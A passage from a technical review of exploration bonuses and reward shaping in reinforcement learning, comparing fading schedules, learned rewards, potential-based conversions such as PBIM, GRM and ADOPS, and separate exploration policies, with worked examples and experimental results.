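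Another test had three objects, whose values the environment drew at random at the start of each lifetime and then kept fixed. A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always picks C earns 0.25 per episode on average, while one that tries both A and C and then sticks with the better one earns about 0.40 per episode from then on. In a lifetime where A was worth 0.2 and C was worth 0.1, the learned reward led the agent to A in the first episode, to C in the second and back to A from the third. It penalized B throughout.

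When the researchers repeated the training with the return of a single episode as the objective, performance on this task was worse. Trying A will often lower the current episode's return, so this objective discourages it. Performance also fell when the reward network received only the current step instead of the history, because the current step does not show whether the agent has already tried an object.

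In a third test, exploration came back late in the lifetime. A was worth 1 or −1 and C the opposite, and the two swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the behaviour that was currently best. This made the agent's choices more random, and it adapted faster after the swap than agents trained on the extrinsic reward or with a count bonus. A schedule that had already faded exploration to zero would have prevented this late exploration.

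Zheng and colleagues averaged the results over 30 runs, but the learned reward had a large advantage over the bonuses because it had already been trained on many lifetimes of the same kind of task, whereas agents with a count bonus or ICM started from nothing. The environments were also small grids, although one of them had more than three billion possible states.

A reward trained with one kind of agent also worked for Q-learning agents, even though the optimal reward depends on the agent in theory. It also worked for agents whose left and right moves were swapped, along with their up and down moves, because it depends on what happens to the agent rather than on which action the agent chooses.

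Bahrpeyma distinguishes rewards that a designer adds to the extrinsic reward from rewards that replace it. The lifetime reward replaces it, so there is no bonus weight to lower, and the agent's final policy is good only if the reward function still directs the agent toward the task at the end. Zheng and colleagues measured this in experiments but did not prove it.

### Fading a learned reward by schedule

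The simplest way to make a learned reward fade is to lower its outer weight, such as λ in LIRPG. If the learned reward stays between −1 and 1, the loss bound 2λ/(1 − γ) goes to zero with λ, whatever the network learns. The convergence argument for SARSA in small problems also applies. These results show that fading preserves the optimal policy in the limit, but not that it benefits the agent.

The size of the learned reward must be limited, because otherwise the network could double its output each time the schedule halved the weight, leaving the agent's training reward unchanged. Fading also removes any help the reward gave with a permanent limitation of the agent, so the agent that plans five steps ahead would have the same trouble as before. Zheng, Oh and Singh kept λ constant within each run, so their results give no evidence about how LIRPG would perform under a fading schedule.

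### Learning the weight

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, left the extra reward fixed and learned how much of it to use. A designer supplies a shaping reward f(s, a), and the agent trains on

r(s, a) + z(s, a) · f(s, a),

where z is a learned weight that can differ between states and actions and can be positive, zero or negative. The policy maximizes this total, and the weights change so as to raise the extrinsic return of the resulting policy.

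If the agent could solve the inner problem exactly, this objective would preserve the optimal policy without any fading. The weights z can always be set to zero everywhere, which gives a policy with the best extrinsic return, so the best weights must do at least as well. Chen and colleagues impose a similar requirement as a constraint in EIPO. But in the algorithms of Hu and colleagues, the policy gets a limited number of updates between weight changes, so it may be far from the best policy for any of the weights.

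Hu and colleagues prove a formula for the gradient of the extrinsic return with respect to the weights, assuming that the policy changes smoothly with them. They don't prove that the weights converge or that the final policy is optimal. Their three algorithms approximate the gradient differently. One gives the weights to the policy as an input. Another, like LIRPG, traces the effect of the weights through the latest policy update, and the third also carries forward their effect through earlier updates.

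The researchers tested these algorithms on a task in which an agent must balance a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. All weights started at 1. When the shaping reward favoured pushes that straightened the pole, the average weights rose to 1.5 and 1.8 for the two algorithms that trace policy updates. When the researchers reversed the shaping reward, so that straightening the pole brought a penalty of 0.1, the learned weights turned negative.

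The weights did not settle at zero in either case. A negative weight turns a penalty for the right action into a reward for it, so reversing a harmful shaping reward is often more useful than removing it. In the version where the agent can vary how hard it pushes, the two algorithms that trace policy updates balanced the pole for about 180 steps despite the harmful reward, close to what PPO achieved without that reward. Adding the harmful reward directly kept performance low throughout. These results are averages of 20 runs.

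A single learned weight for all states did even better in both tests, because the shaping reward was equally helpful or harmful in every state. The single weight did worse when the reward was helpful if the pole leaned right and harmful if it leaned left, because the agent then needed different weights in different states.

In another test, the shaping reward encouraged simulated robots to use little force, which can conflict with moving fast. On a one-legged hopping robot, the force dropped and then rose again under the two algorithms that trace policy updates. Hu and colleagues interpret this as the algorithms learning that low force did not help. Both algorithms earned much more extrinsic reward on this robot than PPO with the shaping reward simply added.

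### Adding a bonus that shrinks with visits

A learned reward usually needs some extrinsic reward before it can learn anything. In the LIRPG example, the change in the intrinsic reward is proportional to the gap Δ between the two actions, and an agent that has never earned anything sees no gap. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022), in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, therefore add a count bonus. Their method, ExploRS, trains the agent on

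r(s, a) + R_φ(s, a) + B(s), with B(s) = λ/√N(s),

where R_φ is the learned reward. N(s) is the number of visits to s, or to a group of similar states, plus a constant that caps the bonus at a chosen maximum. The method raises R_φ for an action, relative to the other actions in the same state, when the extrinsic return that followed was higher than expected.

The exploration bonus fades with experience, so in the limit the agent trains on r + R_φ. But the learned reward R_φ has no decaying weight, and nothing else in the method makes it vanish. If the agent has found only a minor reward, R_φ will make the actions that led to it even more attractive.

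Devidze and colleagues prove a result about learning speed, not the limit, for a chain of states in which the agent starts n₁ steps from a goal on the right and n₂ steps from a dead end on the left. The table gives the number of steps a simplified learner needs to find an optimal policy, with the values for n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40.

| Reward used in training | Steps needed | For n₁ = 20, n₂ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
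| Extrinsic only | At least 2^(n₁−1) on average | At least 524,288 |
| With learned reward | At least 2^(n₁−1) on average | At least 524,288 |
| With count bonus | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| With both | At most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | 62 |

The learned reward alone has the same lower bound as no shaping, because it doesn't help the agent reach the goal for the first time. The count bonus gets the agent there, and the learned reward then helps the agent learn quickly from reaching it. The theorem covers only this chain and simplified versions of each method.

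In experiments on a chain, a set of rooms and a task with a key, ExploRS learned faster than either of its parts alone and the other methods. Some versions of these tasks contained a distractor, a state with a reward of 0.01, compared with 1 at the goal. In the key task with distractors, the three methods that used a learned reward without a bonus did worse than training with no shaping. One of them was an adaptation of LIRPG that did not compute the original algorithm's gradient, so this result may not apply to LIRPG itself.

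ExploRS also updates the policy more often than the learned reward, to keep training stable. Devidze (2024) warns more generally in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that rewards which adapt to the learner can destabilize its learning. Devidze and colleagues leave analyzing convergence and stability to future work, so the evidence that R_φ ends up harmless comes from these small tasks. Belief reward shaping has a proof of its behavior in the limit because observed rewards gradually replace the designer's guess. ExploRS has no such mechanism for R_φ, which depends on the extrinsic rewards the agent has found.

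## Is fading better than rewards that never change the optimum?

The wrong policy can stay optimal until a fading bonus drops below a certain weight, which designers can seldom calculate. Two other approaches preserve the optimum throughout training. One converts the bonus into a form that doesn't change which policy is optimal. The other trains one policy to explore with the bonus and another to learn the task without it. Each has drawbacks that fading avoids, and in one experiment the converted bonus kept the agent from learning anything.

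### Paying the bonus and taking it back

The 1999 theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't cover ordinary novelty bonuses. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), that converts them into a potential-based form. PBIM adds the bonuses to the reward as usual during an episode, then subtracts them all at the last step. To make up for discounting, it multiplies a bonus received k steps before the end by 1/γᵏ before subtracting it.

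Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, extended this to Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus from the agent's reward. A matching function sets what share of each bonus to subtract at each step. The shares for one bonus must add up to 1, and none may be subtracted before the agent receives that bonus. In the versions they tested, GRM subtracts each bonus after D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. With D = 0, GRM cancels each bonus immediately. With D as long as the episode, GRM is the same as PBIM.

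Suppose an episode lasts five steps, γ = 0.9, and the bonuses are 1, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

| Step | Plain bonus | PBIM | GRM, D = 1 | GRM, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.11 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.61 | −0.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 | −0.23 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −4.62 | −1.11 | −1.73 |
| Discounted total | 3.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PBIM subtracts 1/0.9⁴ + 1/0.9³ + 0.5/0.9² + 1/0.9 = 4.62 from the agent's reward at step 5. The bonus for step 5 cancels out because PBIM would add and subtract it in the same step.

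The optimum stays the same because no action changes the total. If the agent chose a familiar square at step 4 and earned no bonus, it would lose 1 at that step. But it would also repay 1/0.9 less one step later, which is worth exactly 1 at step 4.

This works because any sequence of rewards already almost has the potential-based form. Let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. The bonus at step t is then U_t − γU_{t+1}, which is the potential difference for Φ_t = −U_t. The designer doesn't need to know U_t, because the bonus already equals this difference. The repayment changes the potential at the end of the episode, which is the only change needed.

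The proof assumes that the bonus at each step doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. Count-based bonuses, ICM and RND meet this condition, but empowerment, which rewards the agent for being in states where it can influence what happens next, generally doesn't.

Every course of action earns the same total bonus, so an agent that foresaw the repayment would explore no more than an agent without a bonus. The bonus affects behaviour only until the agent learns about the repayment. Forbes and colleagues therefore see the long wait for repayment as an advantage of PBIM, because the agent takes longer to learn that the bonus doesn't favour any course of action. In practice, the influence of the bonus still fades, at a speed that depends on how quickly the agent learns to predict the repayment.

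Delaying the deduction of the bonuses also misleads the agent. If the bonuses are always positive, early steps in an episode look good and the last step looks terrible, even though the last step may be where the agent reaches the goal. Both papers therefore test a normalized version, which subtracts the average bonus from each bonus so that the bonuses and the later deductions both average about zero.

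### Results in small environments

DoorKey is a small grid where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. Forbes and colleagues gave the agent a bonus of α/n, where n is the number of times it has visited its current square in the current episode, with a separate count for when it holds the key. The counts reset every episode, so the bonus never fades with experience. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, an agent next to the goal gets a higher return by waiting there until its fourth visit, because a step's delay lowers the goal's discounted value by 0.005 and another visit adds a bonus of up to 0.0125. The table shows the results for this setting.

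| Reward | Training steps to converge (millions) | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Never | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalized | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalized | Never | 634.7 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalized | 1.19 | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 10, not normalized | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalized | 1.67 | 37.5 |
| GRM, D = 1, not normalized | 5.86 | 35.7 |

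The best converted bonuses brought the agent to the goal in about 37 steps instead of 62, after a fifth of the training. A delay of ten steps worked with or without normalization. With a delay of one step (D = 1), a steady bonus of 1 turns into a steady penalty of about 0.005, because the agent loses slightly more than it receives. This pushes the agent out of areas where the bonus is high. At α = 0.02, the unnormalized version with D = 1 never converged.

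Conversion helped less when the bonus was already harmless. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the agent never gains by waiting next to the goal. The agent with the plain bonus converged after 1.46 million steps, while the one with normalized PBIM took 1.67 million. Forbes and colleagues suggest that an agent in an easy task can learn to ignore the converted bonus before it has solved the task. The spread they report is across 16 copies of the game running in parallel, so it doesn't measure how much separate training runs would differ.

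In Cliff Walking, the agent loses a point per move, loses 100 for stepping off a cliff and gains 100 at the goal. The best route takes 13 moves and returns 88. An agent without a bonus found it in about 500 episodes. With a plain RND bonus, the agent took about 4,000 episodes to reach similar rewards and still settled on a worse route. Agents with the normalized conversions learned nearly as fast as the agent without a bonus, but in the final test only the agents with no bonus and with D = 1 took the best route in all ten runs. So although the conversions preserve the optimal policy, agents did not always learn it within 5,000 episodes.

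The RND bonus did so much harm here partly because the researchers had slowed its fading. They set the predictor's learning rate to one in a million because a faster predictor might have brought the bonus close to zero during training, which would have preserved the optimum without conversion. The experiment shows that conversion can make a lasting bonus harmless, but not that it works better than letting the bonus fade.

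### Long episodes

In their 2025 study, Forbes and colleagues ran both versions of PBIM once each on Montezuma's Revenge, and neither agent ever scored. Episodes there can last 4,500 steps, so with γ = 0.99 the penalty that cancels a first-step bonus can be more than 10¹⁹ times as large as the bonus. In the longest DoorKey episodes, the same factor is at most about 620. The huge penalties in Montezuma's Revenge made the agents settle almost immediately on a single action, standing still.

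With a short delay, GRM avoids the explosion, but the bonus loses much of its effect. D = 1 did best in single trial runs with different delays. In ten runs each, the normalized and unnormalized versions both scored significantly lower than a constant RND bonus (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031). The fading bonus in the same study also had a lower final score than the constant one.

### ADOPS: changing the bonus only where it misleads

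Forbes and colleagues blame part of this failure on the requirement that every action bring the same total bonus, which is stricter than necessary to protect the optimum. Doubling the task reward, for example, adds a reward that depends heavily on the agent's actions but leaves the best policy unchanged. GRM would make this helpful signal neutral between actions.

Their alternative, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only if the bonus would reverse a ranking. The agent keeps separate estimates of future extrinsic and intrinsic reward. For each action, ADOPS compares the extrinsic value Q_E with V_E, the extrinsic value of the current policy. If Q_E is lower, ADOPS reduces the bonus, if necessary, until the action's total value is just below the policy's. Otherwise, it raises the bonus, if necessary, until the action's total value is at least equal to the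 policy's.

Suppose the current policy earns 1.0 in extrinsic reward and 0.5 in intrinsic reward, for a total of 1.5. Another action earns only 0.9 in extrinsic reward, but it gives a bonus of 0.3 and leads to a state whose later bonuses are worth 0.45. Its total is 1.65, so the agent would prefer it. ADOPS cuts the 0.3 bonus to just under 0.15, which brings the total just below 1.5. If the bonus had been 0.1, the total would have been 1.45 and ADOPS would have left the bonus unchanged.

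ADOPS works without episodes and allows bonuses that depend on later actions. Its proof assumes that the agent knows the true values of its current policy, and that the learning algorithm never settles on a policy when changing one action in one state would be clearly better. Real agents can only estimate these values. Before an agent has found any extrinsic reward, Q_E and V_E are both zero, so ADOPS can raise bonuses but never cut them, and the agent would still be drawn to a noisy television. After the agent has found a small reward, ADOPS cuts the bonus for any route that the agent wrongly estimates to be worse, including routes it has hardly tried.

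A variant called ADOPES deals with the poor early estimates by multiplying the correction by a coefficient that rises from 0 to 1 over training, so the agent starts with the plain bonus. Over 20 runs, ADOPES scored higher than a constant RND bonus (p = 0.038), and all three versions of ADOPS that the researchers tested beat the fading bonus by a wide margin (p below 0.0001). The evidence comes from one game, and the result against the constant bonus is modest, given that ADOPES was the best of three variants. ADOPES also relies on a schedule, so, like fading out the bonus, it protects the optimum only at the end of training.

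### One policy to explore, another for the task

The second approach leaves the bonus unchanged but keeps it out of the final policy's reward. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) trains a task policy on the extrinsic reward and an exploration policy on the bonus alone. In this method, called DEEP, both policies learn from a replay buffer that stores all experience. To act, the agent multiplies the two policies' probabilities for each action and rescales the results. If the task policy gives two actions 70% and 30%, and the exploration policy gives them 10% and 90%, the agent takes the second action 79% of the time. The agent rarely takes an action if either policy gives it a very low probability.

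Whitney and colleagues also point out that a replay buffer delays experience-driven fading. Agents usually calculate the bonus when they collect a transition, then store the bonus with the reward. If a square's bonus was 1 on the first visit, the agent still receives 1 each time it replays that visit, even after a hundred visits have cut the current bonus to 0.1. DEEP recalculates the bonus whenever it updates the exploration policy.

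An experiment on a 40 × 40 grid, with a single goal in the corner opposite the start, showed the harm of a lingering bonus. Each agent began with 20 episodes of experience from a skilled policy, so it didn't need to search for the goal. Double DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with neural networks, quickly learned the best route without a bonus. With a count bonus, it kept wandering off to explore. DEEP learned the task as fast as Double DQN without a bonus, and it visited more of the grid during training than Double DQN with the bonus.

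By a rough calculation, the wandering could last about 75 million steps. If reaching the goal pays a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, that reward is worth about 0.46 at the start, 78 moves away. A bonus of 1/√N on every step is worth more than that in total until each square has been visited about 47,000 times. A schedule could end the wandering much sooner, but Whitney and colleagues didn't test one. The test also favours agents without a bonus, since the skilled policy had already done the exploring. Without that head start, Double DQN had seen only a small part of the grid after 100 episodes and had no prospect of finding the goal.

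They then compared the methods on four simulated robot tasks, each in its original form and in a harder version with sparser rewards or less convenient starting positions, with eight runs each. Adding a bonus directly to the reward hurt the base algorithm on two of the original tasks. On the harder versions, it helped on two and hurt on two. DEEP matched or beat the base algorithm on all eight task versions. Separate policies may not explain all of this gain, because DEEP also updates its exploration policy faster and treats untried actions as valuable. DEEP was slower than the base algorithm in a corridor with a tiny goal right beside the start, which random movement finds easily.

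Schäfer and colleagues separate their two policies further, since the exploration policy chooses every action during training. The exploration policy trains on both the extrinsic reward and the bonus.

### The cost of learning from another policy's data

When a separate exploration policy chooses the actions, actor-critic algorithms such as A2C have to weight each step by the task policy's probability of taking the action divided by the exploration policy's. If those probabilities are 90% and 1%, the step gets a weight of 90. In a DeepSea task, Schäfer and colleagues found that some of the sharp drops in return coincided with unstable weights. Clipping the weights with a standard method gave similar results.

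Q-learning doesn't need such weights but can still fail. In the Hallway task with ten cells on either side of the goal, the Q-learning version of their method averaged −0.15 with a count bonus, while A2C averaged 0.49 without any bonus. The same version performed best in DeepSea, where the bonus and the task reward favor the same behavior.

When Schäfer and colleagues trained the exploration policy on the bonus alone, as Whitney and colleagues do, it diverged further from the task policy. The task policy still solved the small DeepSea task but did worse in Hallway. Penalizing the difference between the policies helped here too, but it makes them less separate because each now affects the other.

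Separate policies also can't make up for a bonus that sends the explorer to the wrong places. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can either make an inspection or keep active a randomly changing display that provides no evidence about the world. With a count bonus and a horizon of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximizes the bonus skips the inspection. A task policy trained on this explorer's data would have nothing useful to learn from, even though its objective is unbiased. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) goes further and proposes exploring by tree search, without training any policy to maximize a bonus.

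Some methods look like this approach, but their final policy still depends on the bonus. In *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, Cho and Tran (2026) make several copies of a base policy and train each for a few updates on its own intrinsic reward. They then adjust the base policy so that the copies earn more extrinsic reward. The final policy is the best of the copies, so its last few updates followed an intrinsic reward. It can be optimal only if those updates can lead to an optimal policy from some starting point. With five updates, the method reached the optimum in their discrete environments and came close in the continuous ones.

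### Which conditions favour which method

PBIM suits short episodes or values of γ very close to 1, because its final correction grows as 1/γᴺ for an episode of N steps. In DoorKey, GRM with a moderate delay was more dependable. PBIM also needs a last step, so it can't be used in tasks that never end. GRM with a fixed delay would still make the bonuses cancel in those tasks if they are bounded and γ is below 1, although the published proofs cover only episodic tasks. Fading, ADOPS and separate policies work with or without episodes.

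If people may need to stop training at any moment and use the result, separate policies have the clearest advantage. In the two-loop example, an agent stopped halfway through a linear fade would probably lose 2 of the 10 points available. A separate task policy would choose loop A as soon as its data showed that loop A gives more task reward. This protects only the task policy, because the policy that collects the data still follows the bonus. If behaviour during training matters, as with a real robot, the designer needs a bonus that does not harm the data-collecting policy either.

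When the training budget is long and its length is known, fading is the simplest option. It needs one policy and one extra number, and the designer can reserve the end of training for the task reward alone. A short budget leaves little time for that, so it favours separate policies, especially with algorithms that learn well from stored data. Separate policies are riskier with PPO and other algorithms that learn from their own recent actions, because of the correction weights.

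When rewards are very sparse and episodes are long, the designer may have to accept a bonus that still affects the optimum for much of training. In Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPES and even a constant bonus did better than the one fading schedule that Forbes and colleagues tried. There is no comparable test of separate policies against a well-chosen schedule, since Whitney and colleagues and Schäfer and colleagues both compared their methods with bonuses that shrink only as the agent gains experience.

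## Does behaviour learned under the bonus persist after it is gone?

Separate policies keep the bonus out of the final agent, but an agent with a single policy has to have it removed during training. When the bonus weight reaches zero, the agent's objective is correct, but its value estimates, stored experience and choice of actions still reflect the period when it was rewarded for exploring. Pham and colleagues prove that decaying the bonus does not undo the earlier updates. How long those updates continue to affect behaviour depends on the learner. This persistence is harmful when the agent keeps preferring loop B, but useful when it remembers the way to a distant key.

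### Old bonuses in the value estimates

In the two-loop example with γ = 0.9, an agent trained at β = 1 until its estimates settle will value loop B at 18 and loop A at 10. If the bonus then stops abruptly, loop B is worth only 8. With a step size of 0.1, each visit moves the estimate for loop B a tenth of the way towards 0.8 plus 0.9 times the current estimate. Most of this target is the current estimate, so the error shrinks by only 1% per visit. The error starts at 10 and must fall below 2 before loop A looks better, which takes about 160 visits. An agent that estimated only the next reward would need 16 visits.

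The delay grows in proportion to 1/(α(1 − γ)), where α is the step size. With γ = 0.99, it would be about 1,600 visits.

A gradual fade avoids most of this. The estimate then lags the true shaped value by about 100 visits. If β falls linearly to zero over 10,000 visits to loop B, the estimate is only about 0.1 too high at the end. An agent that knows the value of loop A will have switched to it earlier, when β was about 0.19.

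Knowing the value of loop A is the harder condition to meet. Suppose the agent's estimate for loop A started at 0. After m visits it is 10(1 − 0.99ᵐ), which passes 8 only at about the 160th visit. An agent that left loop A after 100 visits values it at 6.3. Its estimate for loop B falls from 18 to 8 and stops there. A greedy agent therefore wrongly stays in loop B forever, even though it now has the right objective and an accurate value for that loop.

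Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, came close to directly testing what a bonus leaves behind in the value estimates. Their version of Cliff Walking gives a reward of 1 at the goal, −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. Tabular Q-learning agents also received an intrinsic reward of 0 for trying an action in a state for the first time and −1 for every repeat. One group added this to the extrinsic reward. The other group learned it in a separate value function U and chose the action with the highest Q + κU, where κ is the bonus weight. After 30 episodes, the researchers set the weight to zero and stopped all learning.

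Across 100 runs, the returns of the agents with added bonuses dropped sharply. The agents with separate values kept performing well because Q had never contained a bonus. The drop probably occurred because, during learning, repeating an action lowers its estimate until the agent tries something else. Once the estimates freeze, nothing pushes an agent out of a loop that its values lead it into.

The same thing happened in a second task, in which a taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger. Each wrong pick-up or drop-off cost 0.1. Exploration ended once an agent had passed five test episodes in a row. Both kinds of agent managed this in nine cases out of ten. Agents with separate values took 111 episodes on average and then scored 0.08, while agents with added bonuses took 242 and then scored −33.26. If that score is a plain sum of rewards, it corresponds to more than 300 wrong pick-ups or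 drop-offs per episode.

On Cliff Walking, learning stopped at the same time as the bonus, so the experiment measures how much of the bonus remained in the estimates but not how quickly more training would have removed it.

### Old bonuses in stored data

Old bonuses in a replay buffer, which Whitney and colleagues warn about, can prolong the effect far more than a slow estimate does.

Suppose the buffer holds a million steps from loop B, each with a stored bonus of 1. After the bonus stops, the average bonus in the buffer has to fall below 0.2 before loop A looks better. This takes 800,000 new steps if they replace the oldest ones, or four million if the buffer keeps everything.

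*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) measured how well old data can preserve learned behaviour, although its learners had no exploration bonus. They first learned from people to act properly, even when that meant doing worse on a task, and then trained in a sandbox that rewarded only task completion. Without replay, the learned conduct disappeared in every run, and the probability of a violation rose to 1. With full replay of the earlier experience, that probability was at most 0.0001 both before and after the sandbox. When the conduct did reverse, the probability of a violation exceeded 0.99 within five exposures to each situation at every learning rate tested.

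The analogy with bonuses is loose, because here people wanted the old behaviour to last. But the mechanism doesn't depend on what people want. Old data that still carry the old signal can outweigh any amount of new training mixed with them.

### Alternatives the agent no longer tries

An estimate that is too low, like the 6.3 for loop A, stays too low unless something makes the agent return. The bonus did that, and after it fades only the policy's remaining randomness can.

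Agents that learn by policy gradient have an additional problem. The updates to an action's score shrink with the action's probability, so the score of an action that the agent has almost stopped choosing barely changes, even if that action is clearly the best. The table gives the number of updates before the agent chooses the better action half the time, for the two actions worth 1 and 0.8, with exact gradients and a step size of 0.4 as before.

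| Starting probability of the better action | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 680 |
| 0.1% | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 63,000 |
| One in a million | 6.25 million |

A bonus can easily produce starting points like those in the lower rows. At β = 1, loop B's shaped value is 8 higher than loop A's. Even with an entropy bonus at a temperature of 0.5, the best policy for that reward picks loop A with a probability of about e⁻¹⁶, or one in nine million. A slow fade gives the policy time to recover, since at β = 0.3 the best policy at this temperature would already pick loop A 12% of the time. But the small gradients prevent the policy from keeping up as β falls.

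Mei and colleagues simulated the problem with three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Both starting policies chose the worst action 94% of the time. One gave the best action a probability of 5% and the middle one 1%, and was close to the optimum after 100 updates. The other reversed those two probabilities and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from the middle action.

The first update shows why. Both good actions are far better than the average reward of about 0.15, so both scores rise, but the score of the middle action, which starts at 5%, rises more than four times as fast as that of the best action, which starts at 1%. By the time the worst action has become rare, the middle action dominates, and the difference between rewards of 0.9 and 1 pushes the policy only weakly toward the best action. A bonus that has raised one action's probability from 1% to 5% gives that action a head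 start of this size, which remains after the bonus is removed.

In a simulation with five actions and a poor starting policy, the agent spent about eight million updates near a bad choice. With an entropy bonus at a temperature of 0.2, it converged much faster.

These simulations use exact gradients, which favours the agent, because an agent that learns from samples gets no information about an action it never takes. They also use plain gradient steps, whereas most deep-learning agents use optimizers that rescale small gradients, which can speed up escape from a bad starting point as long as the agent still occasionally samples the better action. None of the simulations included a novelty bonus, so they show how long the effects of a bad starting point can last, but not how often a fading bonus creates one.

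### Networks that learn later goals less well

Past training affects a table of values only through its entries, but it can also make a neural network worse at learning. Nikishin and colleagues described one form of this, primacy bias, in 2022. The network overfits to its early data, and the agent ends up with a poor policy. Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that networks can lose the ability to learn after certain kinds of training, an effect called loss of plasticity.

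An agent with a fading bonus is exposed to both. In a task with rare rewards, its early targets consist almost entirely of bonuses, and the targets then keep changing as the bonus weight falls. If the network has adapted to predicting novelty, it may fit the task values more slowly than a new network would. This could plausibly explain why some agents don't recover, but the evidence that it matters for fading bonuses is indirect.

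Some of that evidence comes from training language models. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) tested whether annealing a weight has a lasting effect in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. The weight is part of the preference objective and has nothing to do with exploration. Five runs used a weight of 0.01 for 200 steps, and five others used 0.02 for 200 steps and then 0.01 for another 200. All ten started from the same model, Mistral-7B.

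On a small set of logic questions, where a positive score means that the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, the runs at a constant 0.01 averaged +0.29 and the annealed runs −0.12. The difference has a p-value of 0.032 in a paired t-test and 0.0625 in a rank test, which is the lowest value that test can give with five pairs. Scores for following a required format were also lower in the annealed runs, at −1.02 compared with −0.76.

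Pollanen concludes that annealing from a high weight is not safe for DPO. However, the annealed runs also trained for twice as long, so the extra 200 steps alone could have caused the damage. A 400-step run at 0.01 would have separated the effect of training length from that of the starting weight. It is also unclear which setting is stronger, because Pollanen treats a larger weight as more pressure to fit the preferences, whereas in the usual derivation of DPO a larger weight keeps the model closer to its starting point.

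### Do finished agents carry the marks of their bonus?

If a bonus leaves lasting habits, agents trained with one should behave differently from agents trained without. In the MiniGrid comparison by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, agents trained with plain bonuses scored 0.27 to 0.99 on the scale from 0 to 2. Two agents would score 0.2 if one spent a tenth of its time in places the other never visited and they otherwise behaved the same.

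The study reports no score comparing one group of unaided agents with another, so it is hard to judge how much of a score is due to chance. Failed runs make this harder. On two of the maps, the unaided agents failed in two of ten runs, and two failures alone could produce a score of up to 0.4. The agents with a count bonus scored 0.40 on one of these maps, where they solved the task more reliably than the unaided agents.

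In the same study, the researchers also converted each bonus with GRM, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is a better control, though they did not include it for this purpose. The table gives the average score of the three kinds of bonus on each map.

| Map | Plain bonus | Bonus converted with GRM |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door (8 × 8) | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Empty room | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Four rooms | 0.74 | 0.71 |
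| Red and blue doors | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| All four | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Agents with converted bonuses differed from the unaided agents as much as agents with plain bonuses did, so a change in the optimal policy can't explain most of the difference. Either the bonus altered training in ways that lasted, or agents in these tasks vary this much even without a bonus.

A high score can accompany better or worse behaviour. In the empty room, the most efficient route runs along the top wall and down the right side, because each turn costs a step. Agents trained without a bonus sometimes took other routes, while agents with an entropy bonus kept almost entirely to the efficient one and scored 0.77. On the map with two doors, agents with the same kind of bonus scored 0.99 because they learned to open the red door and ignore the blue one, though the task required opening both.

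Villalobos-Arias and colleagues never switched a bonus off, so they did not test persistence directly. The count bonus did shrink as visits accumulated, but agents trained with it on the locked-door map still wandered along the edges at the end of training. The researchers think that agents with shrinking bonuses and agents without a bonus would probably reach the same policy, given enough time.

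### When useful behaviour disappears

Behaviour learned under a bonus, such as following a route to a key, persists after the bonus is faded out only if the extrinsic reward takes over. If the agent regularly reaches the goal while the bonus is still there, the value of the goal spreads back to the earlier steps and keeps the agent on the route. If it hasn't reached the goal, no step of the route gives any reward once the bonus is gone. Most agents trained with PPO also receive a small entropy bonus, which is highest when actions are chosen at random. With no other reward, this bonus pushes the policy towards random actions, and the agent loses the route even though the task doesn't penalise it.

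Even a reward the agent has found may be too weak to keep it following a long route once the bonus is gone. In the television maze, where the goal was worth 0.067 at the start, a weighted bonus of 0.01 per step along the 270-step route would be worth about 0.93, or 14 times as much. When the bonus ended, the agent would lose most of its incentive to take the route.

The most striking loss of behaviour occurred on Montezuma's Revenge, where performance collapsed when Forbes and colleagues faded out an RND bonus. Agents with a constant bonus did better, so the loss came with the fade, not the length of training.

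The comparison with a constant bonus is necessary because agents sometimes forget even when their reward doesn't change. On the empty MiniGrid map, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues saw sudden forgetting late in training in a run that kept the weight of its entropy bonus constant.

Learned behaviour can also be lost while the bonus is still on. Suppose two corridors of 200 squares lead away from a junction. The agent explores the first 100 squares of the left corridor thousands of times, then wanders into the right one and spends a long time there. The first 100 squares on the left now give almost no bonus, and the full bonus begins at square 101. If the agent has meanwhile forgotten how to walk down the left corridor, no reward leads it back to where it stopped exploring. Ecoffet and colleagues named this problem detachment when they introduced the Go-Explore algorithm in 2019. Go-Explore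 avoids it by keeping an archive of places the agent has reached, returning to one of them, and only then exploring.

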